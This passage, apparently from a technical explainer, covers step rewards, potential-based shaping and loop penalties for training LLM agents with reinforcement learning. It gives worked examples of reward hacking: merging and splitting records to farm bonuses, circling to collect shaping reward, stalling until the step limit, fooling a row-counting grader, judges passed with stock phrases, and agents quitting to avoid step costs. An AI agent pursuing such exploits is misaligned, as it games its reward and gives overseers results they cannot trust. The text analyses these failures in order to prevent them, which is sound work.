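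The calculation uses the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, $\bar{\ell}_k$, after $k$ tool calls. This is 0 when the model is certain of the answer and negative otherwise. The method turns it into a gap, $d_k = 0.1 - \bar{\ell}_k$, in which the 0.1 prevents division by numbers close to zero. The reward for the next tool call depends on how much of the gap it closes:

$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

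Halving the gap earns $\log 2$, or about 0.69, wherever the agent starts. A call that changes nothing earns 0, and one that makes the correct answer less probable earns a negative reward. The table applies the formula to an invented episode. Its last column shows the rewards after a further adjustment, which gives each call a weighted average of its own reward and the next two.

| Tool call | Gap afterwards | Reward for the call | With look-ahead |
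|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.0 | | |
| Search that lists a useful page | 4.0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Open the useful page | 2.0 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Repeat the search | 2.0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Open a misleading page | 2.5 | −0.22 | 0.59 |
| Open a page with the answer | 0.5 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

The rewards in the third column add up to $\log(4.0/0.5)$, or 2.08. This total depends only on the first and last gaps, so the agent can't increase it by adding useless searches. The first search earns nothing, even though the agent needed it to find the useful page.

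Tao and colleagues added the look-ahead to correct this, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. The first search now gets credit, but so do the repeated search and the misleading page, because the agent found the answer soon afterwards. The researchers deliberately accepted that the total would no longer depend only on the start and end of the run. In their tests, moderate look-ahead raised accuracy from 30.0% to as much as 35.6%, while the longest look-ahead lowered it to 28.9%.

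The episode's final outcome still has the most influence. Each action's advantage is the usual GRPO advantage for that outcome plus 0.2 times the action's step reward, and the last few calls get an extra share of the outcome advantage. The method doesn't normalise step rewards within the group. If all eight episodes in a group fail, the outcome advantage is 0, but the model can still learn from the step rewards which searches brought it closer.

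On BrowseComp-Plus, the method raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 7.2% to 35.6%. GRPO with outcome rewards alone reached 30.0%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the step rewards. A 30-billion-parameter model went from 8.4% before training to 36.4% with GRPO and 42.6% with step rewards added. Averaged over four benchmarks, the method beat GRPO by 4.5 points for the smaller model and 5.6 for the larger. The experiments that varied one part of the method at a time were single training runs, so their small differences may be noise. The method needs a short, known answer, so it can't be used for tasks with many valid results, such as writing a program.

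*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes HCAPO, a method that uses the model to reassess each action after the episode ends. HCAPO adds the successful outcome to the prompt and calculates how probable each past action is given that outcome. Actions more probable than the episode's average get more credit. A safeguard prevents this adjustment from penalising any step in a successful episode. Because the model only scores existing text, the extra pass takes about 8% of training time.

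The method redistributes the credit for a success, so it can't help when every episode in a group fails and earns 0. With a 7B model, the success rate rose from GRPO's 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, averaged over three runs. Tan and colleagues took the GRPO figures from earlier papers.

HCAPO has a much smaller lead over GiGPO, which compares actions that different episodes took from the same state. That lead is over GiGPO's earlier figures of 90.8% and 72.8%. When Liu and colleagues ran GiGPO themselves, it reached 92.4% and 75.3%, higher than HCAPO on both benchmarks. In the BrowseComp-Plus experiments by Tao and colleagues, GiGPO did worse than plain GRPO, perhaps because two long searches rarely pass through the same state.

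Liu and colleagues use step rewards only to find good episodes. They train a separate model to estimate a reward for each step, so that the estimates add up to the episode's final reward. A copy of the agent trains on these estimates for three updates and then attempts the tasks. The system discards the estimates, scores the copy's episodes by their true outcomes, and adds them to the main agent's training, favouring the most successful. These episodes make up one eighth of each batch, and the main agent learns only from real outcomes.

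With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and GRPO, this raised success from 69.0% to 74.7% on ALFWorld and from 65.1% to 70.6% on WebShop, averaged over three runs. With a 7B model, the gains were 1.8 and 6.5 points. Training the copy takes extra computing, which the reported count of training steps leaves out. But the extra training alone doesn't explain the WebShop result, because success was only 64.1% when the copy trained on outcome rewards instead of the estimates.

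Liu and colleagues also trained an agent on the estimated rewards alone. Its success rate on WebShop rose at first and then fell, while the average estimated reward kept rising, because the estimates had stopped matching what the task required. The timing of the reward didn't cause the drop, since for this test they added up the estimates and gave the agent the total once per episode.

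## Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Rewarding each step of progress can let an agent raise its total by repeating one step. Suppose the customer environment has an eighth tool, which splits a merged pair back into two records, and gives 0.1 for every correct merge on top of 1 for a perfect result. An agent that merges one pair ten times, splitting it between merges, earns 1.0 in bonuses, as much as an agent that merges all ten pairs. If it finds a pair on the first page, it can use its other 39 steps for 20 merges and 19 splits and earn 2.0, the same total as a perfect episode with no repeated merges. The highest possible total is 3.1, for an agent that does the whole task and then uses its spare steps to split and remerge one pair before finishing.

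*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) reports this problem in an agent that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In early experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

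Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplify the case to a row of states where each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back total +1, so an agent with no time limit gets more reward by stepping back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If each step back also loses 3 points, the two steps total −2, the same as without the bonus.

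### Paying for the change in progress

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a number for each state that measures how close it is to the goal. When an action takes the environment from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives its original reward plus a shaping reward:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

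Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1. A reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. With $\gamma=1$, the shaping reward is the change in the potential.

Over an episode that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

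The potential of each intermediate state is added when the agent reaches the state and subtracted when it leaves, so it cancels. If the potential is 0 in every final state, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains.

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. All policies start from the same state and so lose the same $\Phi(s_0)$, and whichever had the higher expected return before shaping still has it afterwards. The same argument works from the middle of an episode. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. With shaping it becomes

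$$Q^\pi_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

Every action in $s$ loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, because the equation holds for any policy.

The theorem also has an "only if" part. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any added reward that isn't a difference of potentials may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. For any such bonus, someone could construct an environment in which it makes the wrong policy optimal. The bonus can still be harmless in a particular environment. Without the split tool, no agent can merge a pair twice, and the bonus of 0.1 never makes an unfinished table worth more than a finished one. But the designer is then assuming that no tool can reverse a merge, which stops being true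 if a colleague adds an undo function.

### The customer table with an undo tool

Let the potential be the share of the ten pairs that are currently merged, with $\gamma=1$. Merging a pair correctly adds 0.1 to the reward, and splitting it again subtracts 0.1. The potential drops to 0 when the episode ends, so the last step subtracts all the shaping reward accumulated so far.

| Episode | Original reward | Total with 0.1 per merge | Shaping before the last step | Shaping on the last step | Total with shaping |
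|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pairs merged, correct report | 1 | 2.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 | 1 |
| One pair merged ten times and split nine times | 0 | 1.0 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Eight pairs merged, no report | 0 | 0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

The agent no longer gains reward from the loop, and it still gets feedback at every merge. However, if it misses the goal, merging eight pairs gives no more total reward than merging none. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that in any task that gives reward only at the goal, all finite episodes that miss the goal get the same return.

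For plain GRPO, which uses only the total, this reward is therefore the same as success-only reward, and the model still learns nothing from a group of failures. Strict shaping can help only an algorithm that gives steps separate credit, such as PPO with a critic. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) uses it that way. The potential is 0 at the start and end of each conversation, and the final turn receives the outcome reward minus the credit already given to earlier turns.

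### Where the cancellation fails

Some designers keep the final potential to give partial credit. Fu and colleagues do this for failed episodes. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) also do it in *Tev*, a set of 1,170 terminal tasks for training agents. A generator program builds each task from a hidden correct solution, so the correct contents of the agent's files are known at every stage. The potential is a weighted average of how closely the files match those contents, with each stage's score capped at that of its lowest-scoring prerequisite. An episode's total reward is 1 if the agent passes, plus a quarter of the final potential.

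Any passing episode therefore earns 1.25 and any failing one at most 0.25, but an agent that never passes can still average more than one that sometimes does. An agent that always merges nine of ten customer pairs averages 0.225, while one that completes the task in 15% of episodes and merges nothing in the rest averages about 0.19. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues say openly that they are changing the objective.

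Their tests with a 9-billion-parameter model also compared rewarding the change in potential with rewarding the potential itself after every turn. Both raised the average graded score on a set of computing and mathematics tasks to 0.29, from 0.25 with success-only reward. When the potential itself was the reward, more episodes ran out of context before the agent submitted anything, because the agent earned reward each turn it stayed in a good state. The share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts was 6% instead of 11%, but the set was so small that this is a difference of one task.

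A step limit can accidentally leave the final potential in the total. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the leftover as $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)$ for an episode cut off after $H$ steps. Suppose the customer environment resets the potential to 0 only when the agent calls the finish tool. An agent that has merged eight pairs and can't find the others gets 0 for finishing, but keeps 0.8 if it stalls until step 40. Even an agent with a perfect table and report gets a total of 2 for stalling and only 1 for finishing. The environment must therefore also reset the potential on truncation.

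Clamping step rewards to the range 0 to 1 restores the original exploit, because a split is then no longer penalized while a merge still earns 0.1. Clamping the potential is harmless, because each state still has a single potential value.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that the shaping reward must use the same $\gamma$ as the return. Otherwise, the agent may be able to earn a smaller reward by looping. If training discounts by 0.99 per step but the shaping formula uses 1, merging and then splitting a pair yields $0.1 - 0.99 \times 0.1 = 0.001$ each time.

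#### Normalising within a group

Group normalisation can break the cancellation even when the shaping formula is correct. Some versions of GRPO normalise the rewards of single steps, using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all steps in the group. The shaping rewards $F_t$ of an episode with $T$ steps then add up to

$$\frac{\sum_t F_t - T\mu}{\sigma}$$

The extra term makes the total depend on the episode's length. For instance, if the mean step reward is negative, each additional step raises the total. *A²TGPO* (2026) found that pooling all turns also biases the advantages by position. The average advantage drifted by 1.03 between turns, and normalising each turn position separately removed the drift.

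Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a tiny shaping reward dominate training. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld with a reward of 10 for success. At each step the agent also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and received 0.1 times the change in the prediction's accuracy. These rewards could add at most 0.1 to an episode's total. Yet the agent's success rate ended at 1.0%, compared with 49.5% without them, while its predictions became perfect. It had learned to behave predictably for the full 50 steps.

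When every episode in a group fails, only the shaping reward differs between them. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of that reward, so making it smaller doesn't help. Training collapsed at scales of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. When Wang removed only that division, success recovered to 51.6%, about the same as the 52.6% reached in that setting with no prediction reward. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) cites similar collapses from length penalties on wrong answers.

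Wang's experiment doesn't test the theorem, however, because its potential scored the agent's own predictions instead of the state of the environment and didn't return to 0 at the end. A potential that counts merged customer pairs would be harder to raise without doing the task, though GRPO would magnify it in the same way.

#### Letting a model estimate the potential

In many tasks, progress can't be counted, so developers ask a model to estimate how close the agent is to the goal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that even an incorrect estimate, used as the potential, keeps the order of policies, provided that final states get a potential of 0. The code has to set that 0 because a learned potential won't necessarily produce it, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns.

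A model may also give the same state 0.5 on one call and 0.6 on the next. The code should store each score and use it both when the agent reaches the state and when it leaves, since scores from two separate calls may not cancel. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), the guarantee no longer strictly holds if more than about 1% of the model's scores are unreadable or out of range.

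### Paying for each milestone once

A simpler way to stop the loop is to keep a list of milestones and reward each one only the first time. An agent that repeatedly merges and splits one customer pair then earns 0.1 in total, and bonuses cannot exceed 1.0 per episode.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this prevents repeated collection but doesn't preserve the ranking of policies. With 0.1 per pair and 1 for success, an agent that always stops at nine pairs averages 0.9, which is more than any agent that succeeds less than 45% of the time and otherwise merges nothing. An agent also keeps its bonuses if it later undoes the work, so it could merge all ten pairs, split them again and still have 1.0.

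A reward without the guarantee can still work well. Wang, Tang and colleagues had a language model write reward functions for small neural networks learning to move through grid worlds, then revise the functions after short trial runs. The functions could track which bonuses the agent had already received. In one task, where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, the success rate rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% with it. The researchers flagged any trial run in which the average reward exceeded 0.5 while fewer than 20% of episodes succeeded, in order to catch faulty functions. The same check would catch an agent that collects milestone rewards without finishing the task.

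A designer can turn the list of milestones into a potential by counting those that hold now instead of those the agent has ever reached. Ng and colleagues built a potential this way for a grid world where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order.

### Shaping for search agents

*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) applies strict shaping to agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. As in *TRACE*, a frozen copy of the agent's model scores the correct answer after each turn, but *TIPS* uses the answer's log-probability as the potential. The final potential is 0, and training uses PPO. Averaged over seven question sets, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way gave exactly the right answer 41.7% of the time, compared with 37.3% for PPO with outcome rewards only. Scoring the turns added about 12% to the computation.

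*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for an answer key. Its method, SIOP, runs the same question several times and groups the final answers by meaning. Each group gets a weight based on its share of the attempts and on how well the search results support it. An attempt's potential at any point is the weight of the group its final answer falls into, multiplied by the log-probability the model assigns at that point to that group's answers.

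Suppose five of eight attempts answer "Lyon" and three answer "Paris", and the search results support both equally. In an attempt that ends with "Lyon", a search that doubles the probability of that answer changes the potential by $0.625 \times \log 2$, or 0.43. In an attempt that ends with "Paris", an equally useful search changes it by only 0.26. The last turn also earns a reward based on the group's weight. If the correct answer is "Paris", training therefore favours "Lyon", the more common but wrong answer.

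A detour that leaves the probability unchanged gets no net reward. But the final potential isn't 0, and SIOP normalises the rewards of all turns in a group together, so its rewards have the form of potential-based shaping without the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. SIOP also has no correct-answer reward, so there is no original optimum to preserve.

| Average exact match on seven question sets | 4B model | 8B model |
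|---|---|---|
| No answer key: reward for the most common answer | 34.4% | 37.4% |
| No answer key: reward for the answer's share of attempts | 35.3% | 37.7% |
| No answer key: SIOP | 36.0% | 38.8% |
| With answer key: GRPO | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| With answer key: reward for each turn | 36.9% | 40.1% |

With the 4B model, leaving out the turn rewards lowered SIOP's result to 34.6%. Keeping them but summing them over each episode gave 35.1%, so crediting turns separately seems to account for part of the gain. With only one figure per setting, these differences of about a point could easily be noise. More notably, the 8B model matched GRPO even though it was trained without correct answers.

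### What the theorem doesn't protect

The theorem covers which policy is best, not whether an algorithm finds it or how quickly. For learners that store an estimated value for each action, *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows that shaping is equivalent to starting those estimates at the potential. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which can be bad. If the potential in the customer example were the negative of the share of pairs merged, the best policy would still be to merge all ten pairs, but each correct merge would lower the reward by 0.1, and the learner would get that reward back only at the end.

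Xie and colleagues found that the choice of model for estimating the potential affects performance, even though in theory it can't change which policy is best. Replacing a frozen copy of the agent with Llama 3.1 8B lowered exact match from 41.7% to 29.0%, well below PPO without shaping. The scale of the shaping rewards also mattered. Gains over PPO were between 7% and 12% when the average turn reward was 0.05 to 0.3, but ranged from −3% to +3% when it was larger. Estimating progress can also use many tokens. On mathematics problems, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that a reward for changes in the estimated chance of success outperformed GRPO after the same number of updates, but fell 14.3 points behind when both methods had generated the same number of tokens.

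Shaping also preserves any faults in the original reward. If we add a potential for merged pairs to the customer grader that only counts rows, an agent that deletes ten records at random and writes "90" still receives the full reward of 1. With any discount factor below 1, it earns a higher discounted return than an agent that does the merges properly, because it needs only about a dozen steps instead of 17.

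## Penalties for loops and wasted steps

Potential-based shaping stops an agent from earning reward by looping, but it doesn't penalize the loop. Suppose one agent reads page 3 of the customer table 20 times while nothing on it changes, and another reads it once. If both finish within 40 steps, they get the same undiscounted total, even though the extra reads use tokens and tool calls. A designer can discourage these reads by changing the reward, the limit or the tools, but most of these changes also affect agents that aren't looping.

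### Detecting a loop

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, use an exact test for loops. Their detector first normalises each tool call $a_t$ so that spacing and the order of arguments don't matter. It pairs the normalised call $\kappa(a_t)$ with the observation $o_t$ that came back, and looks for the same pair anywhere earlier in the episode:

$$s_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (\kappa(a_t), o_t) = (\kappa(a_i), o_i) \text{ for some } i < t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

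The two observations must match byte for byte. The loop rate is the share of episodes with at least one such step.

In one of their episodes, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it hadn't marked that server as visited. The second and third searches were loops. If the agent had marked the server, the same search could have returned a different one, and repeating it would have been correct. A detector that ignored observations would penalise the repeated search in both cases, as well as an agent that rereads page 3 of the customer table to check a merge.

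Repeated calls that return something new are common. For an untrained Qwen3-8B model, loops made up 24.9% of steps and informative repeats another 10.6%, so about three in ten of the steps flagged by a detector that compared only the calls would not have been loops. Chen and colleagues also tried looser definitions and found that near-duplicate calls, such as the same search with slightly different arguments, were more frequent in tasks the agent solved, so penalising them could discourage useful searching.

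Other systems use different rules. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, treats an agent as stuck only after four consecutive steps with the same action and result. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) trained a small neural network on the opening of the video game Pokémon Red. Its environment checks the last 20 actions for repeating patterns, such as two alternating buttons, and separately counts visits to each map tile. The table applies the three rules to the customer task, where the 20-action window compares tool names instead of buttons.

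| Behaviour | Same call and observation at any earlier step | Four identical results in a row | Two-action cycle in the last 20 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads page 3 twice, nothing changed | flagged | missed | missed |
| Alternates ten times between reading page 3 and looking up record 57, nothing changed | flagged | missed | flagged |
| Merges a pair and rereads its page, ten times | correctly ignored | correctly ignored | wrongly flagged |

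The window produces the same error in the game, where a player walking diagonally alternates "up" and "right" and reaches a new tile with every step. Four in a row is a cautious threshold. It suits software that interrupts the agent, because a false alarm stops useful work, but a small penalty can use a stricter test.

### Five ways to discourage loops

A designer can limit the number of steps, penalize every step, penalize only repeated steps, reduce the final reward as the episode gets longer, or block repeated calls. The next table compares these options on five customer-table episodes, with a reward of 1 for full success. The penalty sizes are only illustrative, and the 40-step limit applies throughout.

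| | Success in 17 steps | Success in 27 steps, ten of them repeats | Gives up at step 1 | Fails at step 40, no repeats | Fails at step 40, 20 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step limit only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 per step | 0.66 | 0.46 | −0.02 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 0.02 per repeat | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Final reward × 0.99 per step | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeated calls blocked | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

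Only the penalty per repeat gives different rewards to the two failures in the last columns. A step limit caps the waste but has no effect on an agent that loops and still finishes within the limit. Blocking stops the repeated tool call from running, but the agent has already used tokens to write it. The penalty per step has the worst side effect, because an honest attempt that fails gets a much lower reward than giving up immediately.

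### When a step cost makes quitting pay

Suppose success is worth 1, each step costs $c$, and the agent must take $n$ more steps for a chance $p$ of success. Continuing is worth $p - cn$ on average and quitting is worth 0, so continuing pays only if

$$p > cn$$

With $c = 0.02$ and $n = 30$, quitting is best whenever the chance of success is below 60%. The steps the agent has already taken don't affect this choice, because their penalty applies whether it quits or continues.

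A per-step penalty could easily ruin training. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, an untrained Qwen3-8B solved about 25% of its tasks and took 15 steps on average. With a reward of 1 for success, a penalty of 0.02 per step would give it an average reward of about $0.25 - 0.30 = -0.05$. Quitting at the first step would earn −0.02, so the agent could improve its reward by giving up before it had learned to do the task.

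The 60% threshold assumes that the agent incurs the penalty for all 30 steps. If every step has its own chance $h$ of completing the task, the penalties stop as soon as the agent succeeds, and another step is worth taking whenever $h$ is greater than the penalty per step, $c$. With $h = 0.025$, the chance of success within 30 steps is 53%, but continuing is still worthwhile because the average total penalty is 0.43. The 60% threshold is therefore too high for a search that could succeed at any step. It fits the customer task better, because the agent has to finish every merge before it receives any reward.

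The formula can also help set the cost $c$. If an agent should keep trying with 40 steps left and a 10% chance of success, $c$ must be below $0.10/40$, or 0.0025. At that limit, a perfect 17-step episode loses about 0.04.

But with GRPO, a smaller step penalty doesn't help when every episode in a group fails. Suppose the penalty is $c$ per step, seven agents fail after 40 steps, and one quits after one step. Their rewards are $-40c$ and $-c$, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels $c$. The agent that quit gets an advantage of +2.65 whether the penalty is 0.02 or 0.0001. Penalizing steps only in successful episodes prevents this, because all failures then get a reward of 0.

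Reducing the final reward as the run gets longer has the same advantage, since a failure earns 0 however long it takes. But it can still discourage careful work. If each step multiplies the reward by 0.99, an agent with a 90% chance of producing a perfect table gains from rereading all five pages only if that raises its chance above about 94.6%. With a penalty of 0.02 per step, rereading would have to raise the chance to 100% just to break even.

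### What happened when Qwen3-8B stopped looping

Chen and colleagues compared ways of handling loops in CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. They tested Qwen3-8B on 300 tasks it had not trained on, with up to 30 rounds per task. Once the history exceeded 4,096 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary.

Replacing the full history with summaries raised the share of tasks in which the agent looped from 29.0% to 57.3%. In a separate test, deleting the agent's latest completed call from its history raised the chance that it immediately repeated the call from 3.3% to 48.8%. Better records didn't solve the whole problem, since loop rates were still 52.0% to 62.7% when the summaries listed past actions.

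The treatments included GRPO with a penalty at each looping step and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. For each loop, the researchers used the looping call as the rejected response. The preferred response was the first later action in the same episode that was neither a loop nor the same call. They discarded loops that the agent never escaped. They collected 8,000 pairs without using task scores, and 82.6% came from failed episodes.

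| Treatment | Loop rate | Task success | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 | 23,900 |
| Reminder when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.85 | 23,200 |
| Blocking repeated calls | 46.7%, counting refused calls | 25.3% | 14.71 | 24,900 |
| GRPO, one loop reward per episode | 47.3% | 25.3% | 13.53 | 21,800 |
| GRPO, penalty at each looping step | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.39 | 13,400 |
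| Preference pairs | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.67 | 12,700 |

The first and last rows average three evaluation runs, and the others are single runs. The penalty worked much better when the algorithm could attach it to the looping step than when it was given as one number per episode. The pairs did better still, perhaps because they also supplied an alternative. When the researchers replaced the good response with a random action from the same history, the loop rate was 41.9%.

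The blocker refused each repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning. In 71.3% of tasks, the agent still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. After training on preference pairs, it did so in 13.6%. With both the blocker and the training, 1.3% of tasks contained an executed loop, and the success rate was 27.7% in a single run.

The 8B model looped less after training but didn't get noticeably better at its tasks, probably because it learned to stop early. The researchers paused 250 episodes just before a loop and recorded each model's next action. The untrained model ended the task at 3.6% of these points, compared with 24.0% after preference training and 26.0% after the GRPO penalty. All three versions took the recorded way out of the loop about 20% of the time.

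Stopping early seems to have been reasonable on the 164 tasks where the preference-trained model averaged four steps or fewer. It solved 30.1% of its attempts at these tasks with an average of 2.7 steps, while the untrained model solved the same share with an average of 13.0. Training with a higher learning rate went too far. The loop rate fell to 0.7% and the agent took only 1.60 steps per task, but success dropped to 19.3%.

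Chen and colleagues explain this danger with a bound. Suppose a summary has removed so much that every action has at least a chance $\delta$ of being a repeat, and the agent can't tell which actions are repeats. To average at most $\varepsilon$ repeats per task, it must average at most $\varepsilon/\delta$ actions. For such an agent, a penalty for repeats works like a step cost. If a quarter of its actions are unrecognised repeats, a penalty of 0.1 per repeat averages 0.025 per step, more than the cost in the quitting example.

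The share of looping steps fell from 22.3% to 4.1% even within steps 5 to 9 of the episodes that got that far, so shorter episodes don't account for the whole improvement.

Larger models did gain in task success. After training on pairs from its own episodes, Qwen3-14B's loop rate fell from 42.9% to 12.3%, and its success rate rose from 45.1% to 52.3%. For Qwen3-32B, the loop rate fell from 38.5% to 12.9% and the success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Summarising the history had lowered these models' success rates by about nine percentage points, and the training recovered about seven. Stronger models may make better use of the steps they save.

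Adding pairs from other environments raised the 8B model's success on CodeGym to 30.3%, with a loop rate of 10.1%. That version also looped less in four other environments, but its success fell in two where success was already rare. It dropped from 7.0% to 5.8% on AppWorld and from 3.5% to 1.5% on ScienceWorld. Success therefore needs to be measured even when the loop rate falls.

### Penalties in games and mathematics

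Before adding penalties, Mudireddy and Patibandla found their Pokémon agent pacing between two tiles, because each movement earned a small reward. They added a small penalty for visiting a tile more than three times in an episode and a larger one for more than five visits. Pressing the same button three times in a row reduced the reward by 0.1, and pressing it more than five times reduced it by another 0.2. The agent earned 1.0 for reaching a new tile. They had first tried penalties about ten times as large, but training collapsed.

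In samples of 1,000 episodes, the share with loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. Movement rose from 27.2% to 68.2% of actions, although the designers had also removed two menu buttons. An episode counted as looping if the agent visited one tile more than ten times or the pattern detector fired more than 20 times. The penalties targeted those same signals, so the drop shows that the agent responded to the penalties, but not that it played better. The trained agent left the house in about 65% of episodes, but there is no comparable figure without the penalties. It could need a person's help to get through dialogue. The button penalty may have contributed to this, because players advance dialogue by pressing A repeatedly.

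*VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses penalties that are milder relative to the reward for success. It trains agents that see images on tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Success earns 10, and each step that leaves the task unfinished deducts 0.1, or 1% of that reward. But the agent also earns 0.5 in every turn for writing its reasoning in the required format. Even if a Sokoban turn uses all three allowed moves and each incurs the penalty, a correctly formatted but unfinished turn still gains 0.2, so the step penalty doesn't make extra turns lower the total reward.

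*VAGEN* also penalises repeated sentences. Some agents had learned stock descriptions that passed a model judge's check regardless of what the picture showed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues subtracted 0.1 when a sentence was among the agent's most frequent and scored below 0.7 for agreement with the true state, so a correct sentence could recur without penalty. The main comparisons in *VAGEN* vary the form of reasoning and how the algorithm assigns credit, so they don't show what either penalty contributed.

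*A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated answers instead of tool calls. After ordinary training on single answers, a model that failed a mathematics problem five times gave the same wrong answer every time in about 70% of cases. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to retry after a wrong answer, given only a message such as "try again". In one version, the reward for a correct answer halved with each attempt, so it was $0.5^n$ on attempt $n$. The model took about 10% fewer actions than with a constant reward and had a similar success rate.

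They also subtracted a penalty for repeated answers:

$$\lambda\left(1-\frac{E}{T}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of attempts, $E$ the number of different answers and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. Five identical answers receive a penalty of $0.8\lambda$, and five different ones receive none. During training, the share of distinct answers rose from 80% to over 90%. Practice at retrying may explain part of that rise. The formula also treats a random guess the same as a new line of reasoning, because any new number reduces the penalty.

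### A loop penalty that shrinks at the floor

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained a model on a single competition problem whose answer is 117. An exact answer earns 1. Otherwise, a judging model awards 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 for five milestones in the solution. If the judge sees circular reasoning and the final answer isn't exact, the response loses 0.3. The total can't go below 0, so the penalty often costs less than 0.3:

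| Response with circular reasoning | Before the penalty | After it | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| All five milestones, wrong answer | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| First four milestones | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| First three | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| First two | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A response that reaches no milestones loses no reward by looping, and such responses are most likely early in training. Looping responses that reach two or three milestones also both score 0, so the reward no longer encourages reaching the third. Halving the partial credit of looping responses would keep them ranked by milestones reached, but those with no credit would still go unpenalized. Training on negative totals would fix both problems.

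Clay and colleagues added the penalty to stop models from repeating early steps to collect partial credit. But each milestone is either present or absent, so repeating it earns nothing unless the judge makes a mistake. Exempting exact answers from the penalty makes sense if a correct result matters more than an efficient one. The model's success on the problem rose from 3.9% to 92.2% with the complete reward, compared with 10.2% when only the exact answer was rewarded. The experiment didn't measure the effect of the loop penalty separately.

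### Polling, retries and second looks

Even the exact detector can flag useful behaviour. Suppose merging two records starts a background job, and the agent checks its status five times. If the first four checks return "running", the detector counts the second, third and fourth as loops, although the agent is right to wait. A tool that returns only when the job has finished avoids the problem. Otherwise, the designer can exempt the status tool up to a reasonable number of calls.

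The loop detector should ignore timestamps and request numbers when it compares observations. Otherwise, adding the time to every observation would make each reread of an unchanged page look new, and the detector would never fire.

A loop detector can also mistake retries for loops. If a tool fails at random on 10% of calls, a successful retry returns something new and isn't flagged, but a retry that fails with the same error message is. About 1% of calls would fail twice this way, and about 16% of episodes with 17 intended calls would include at least one such double failure. The detector should therefore skip failures logged as the environment's own.

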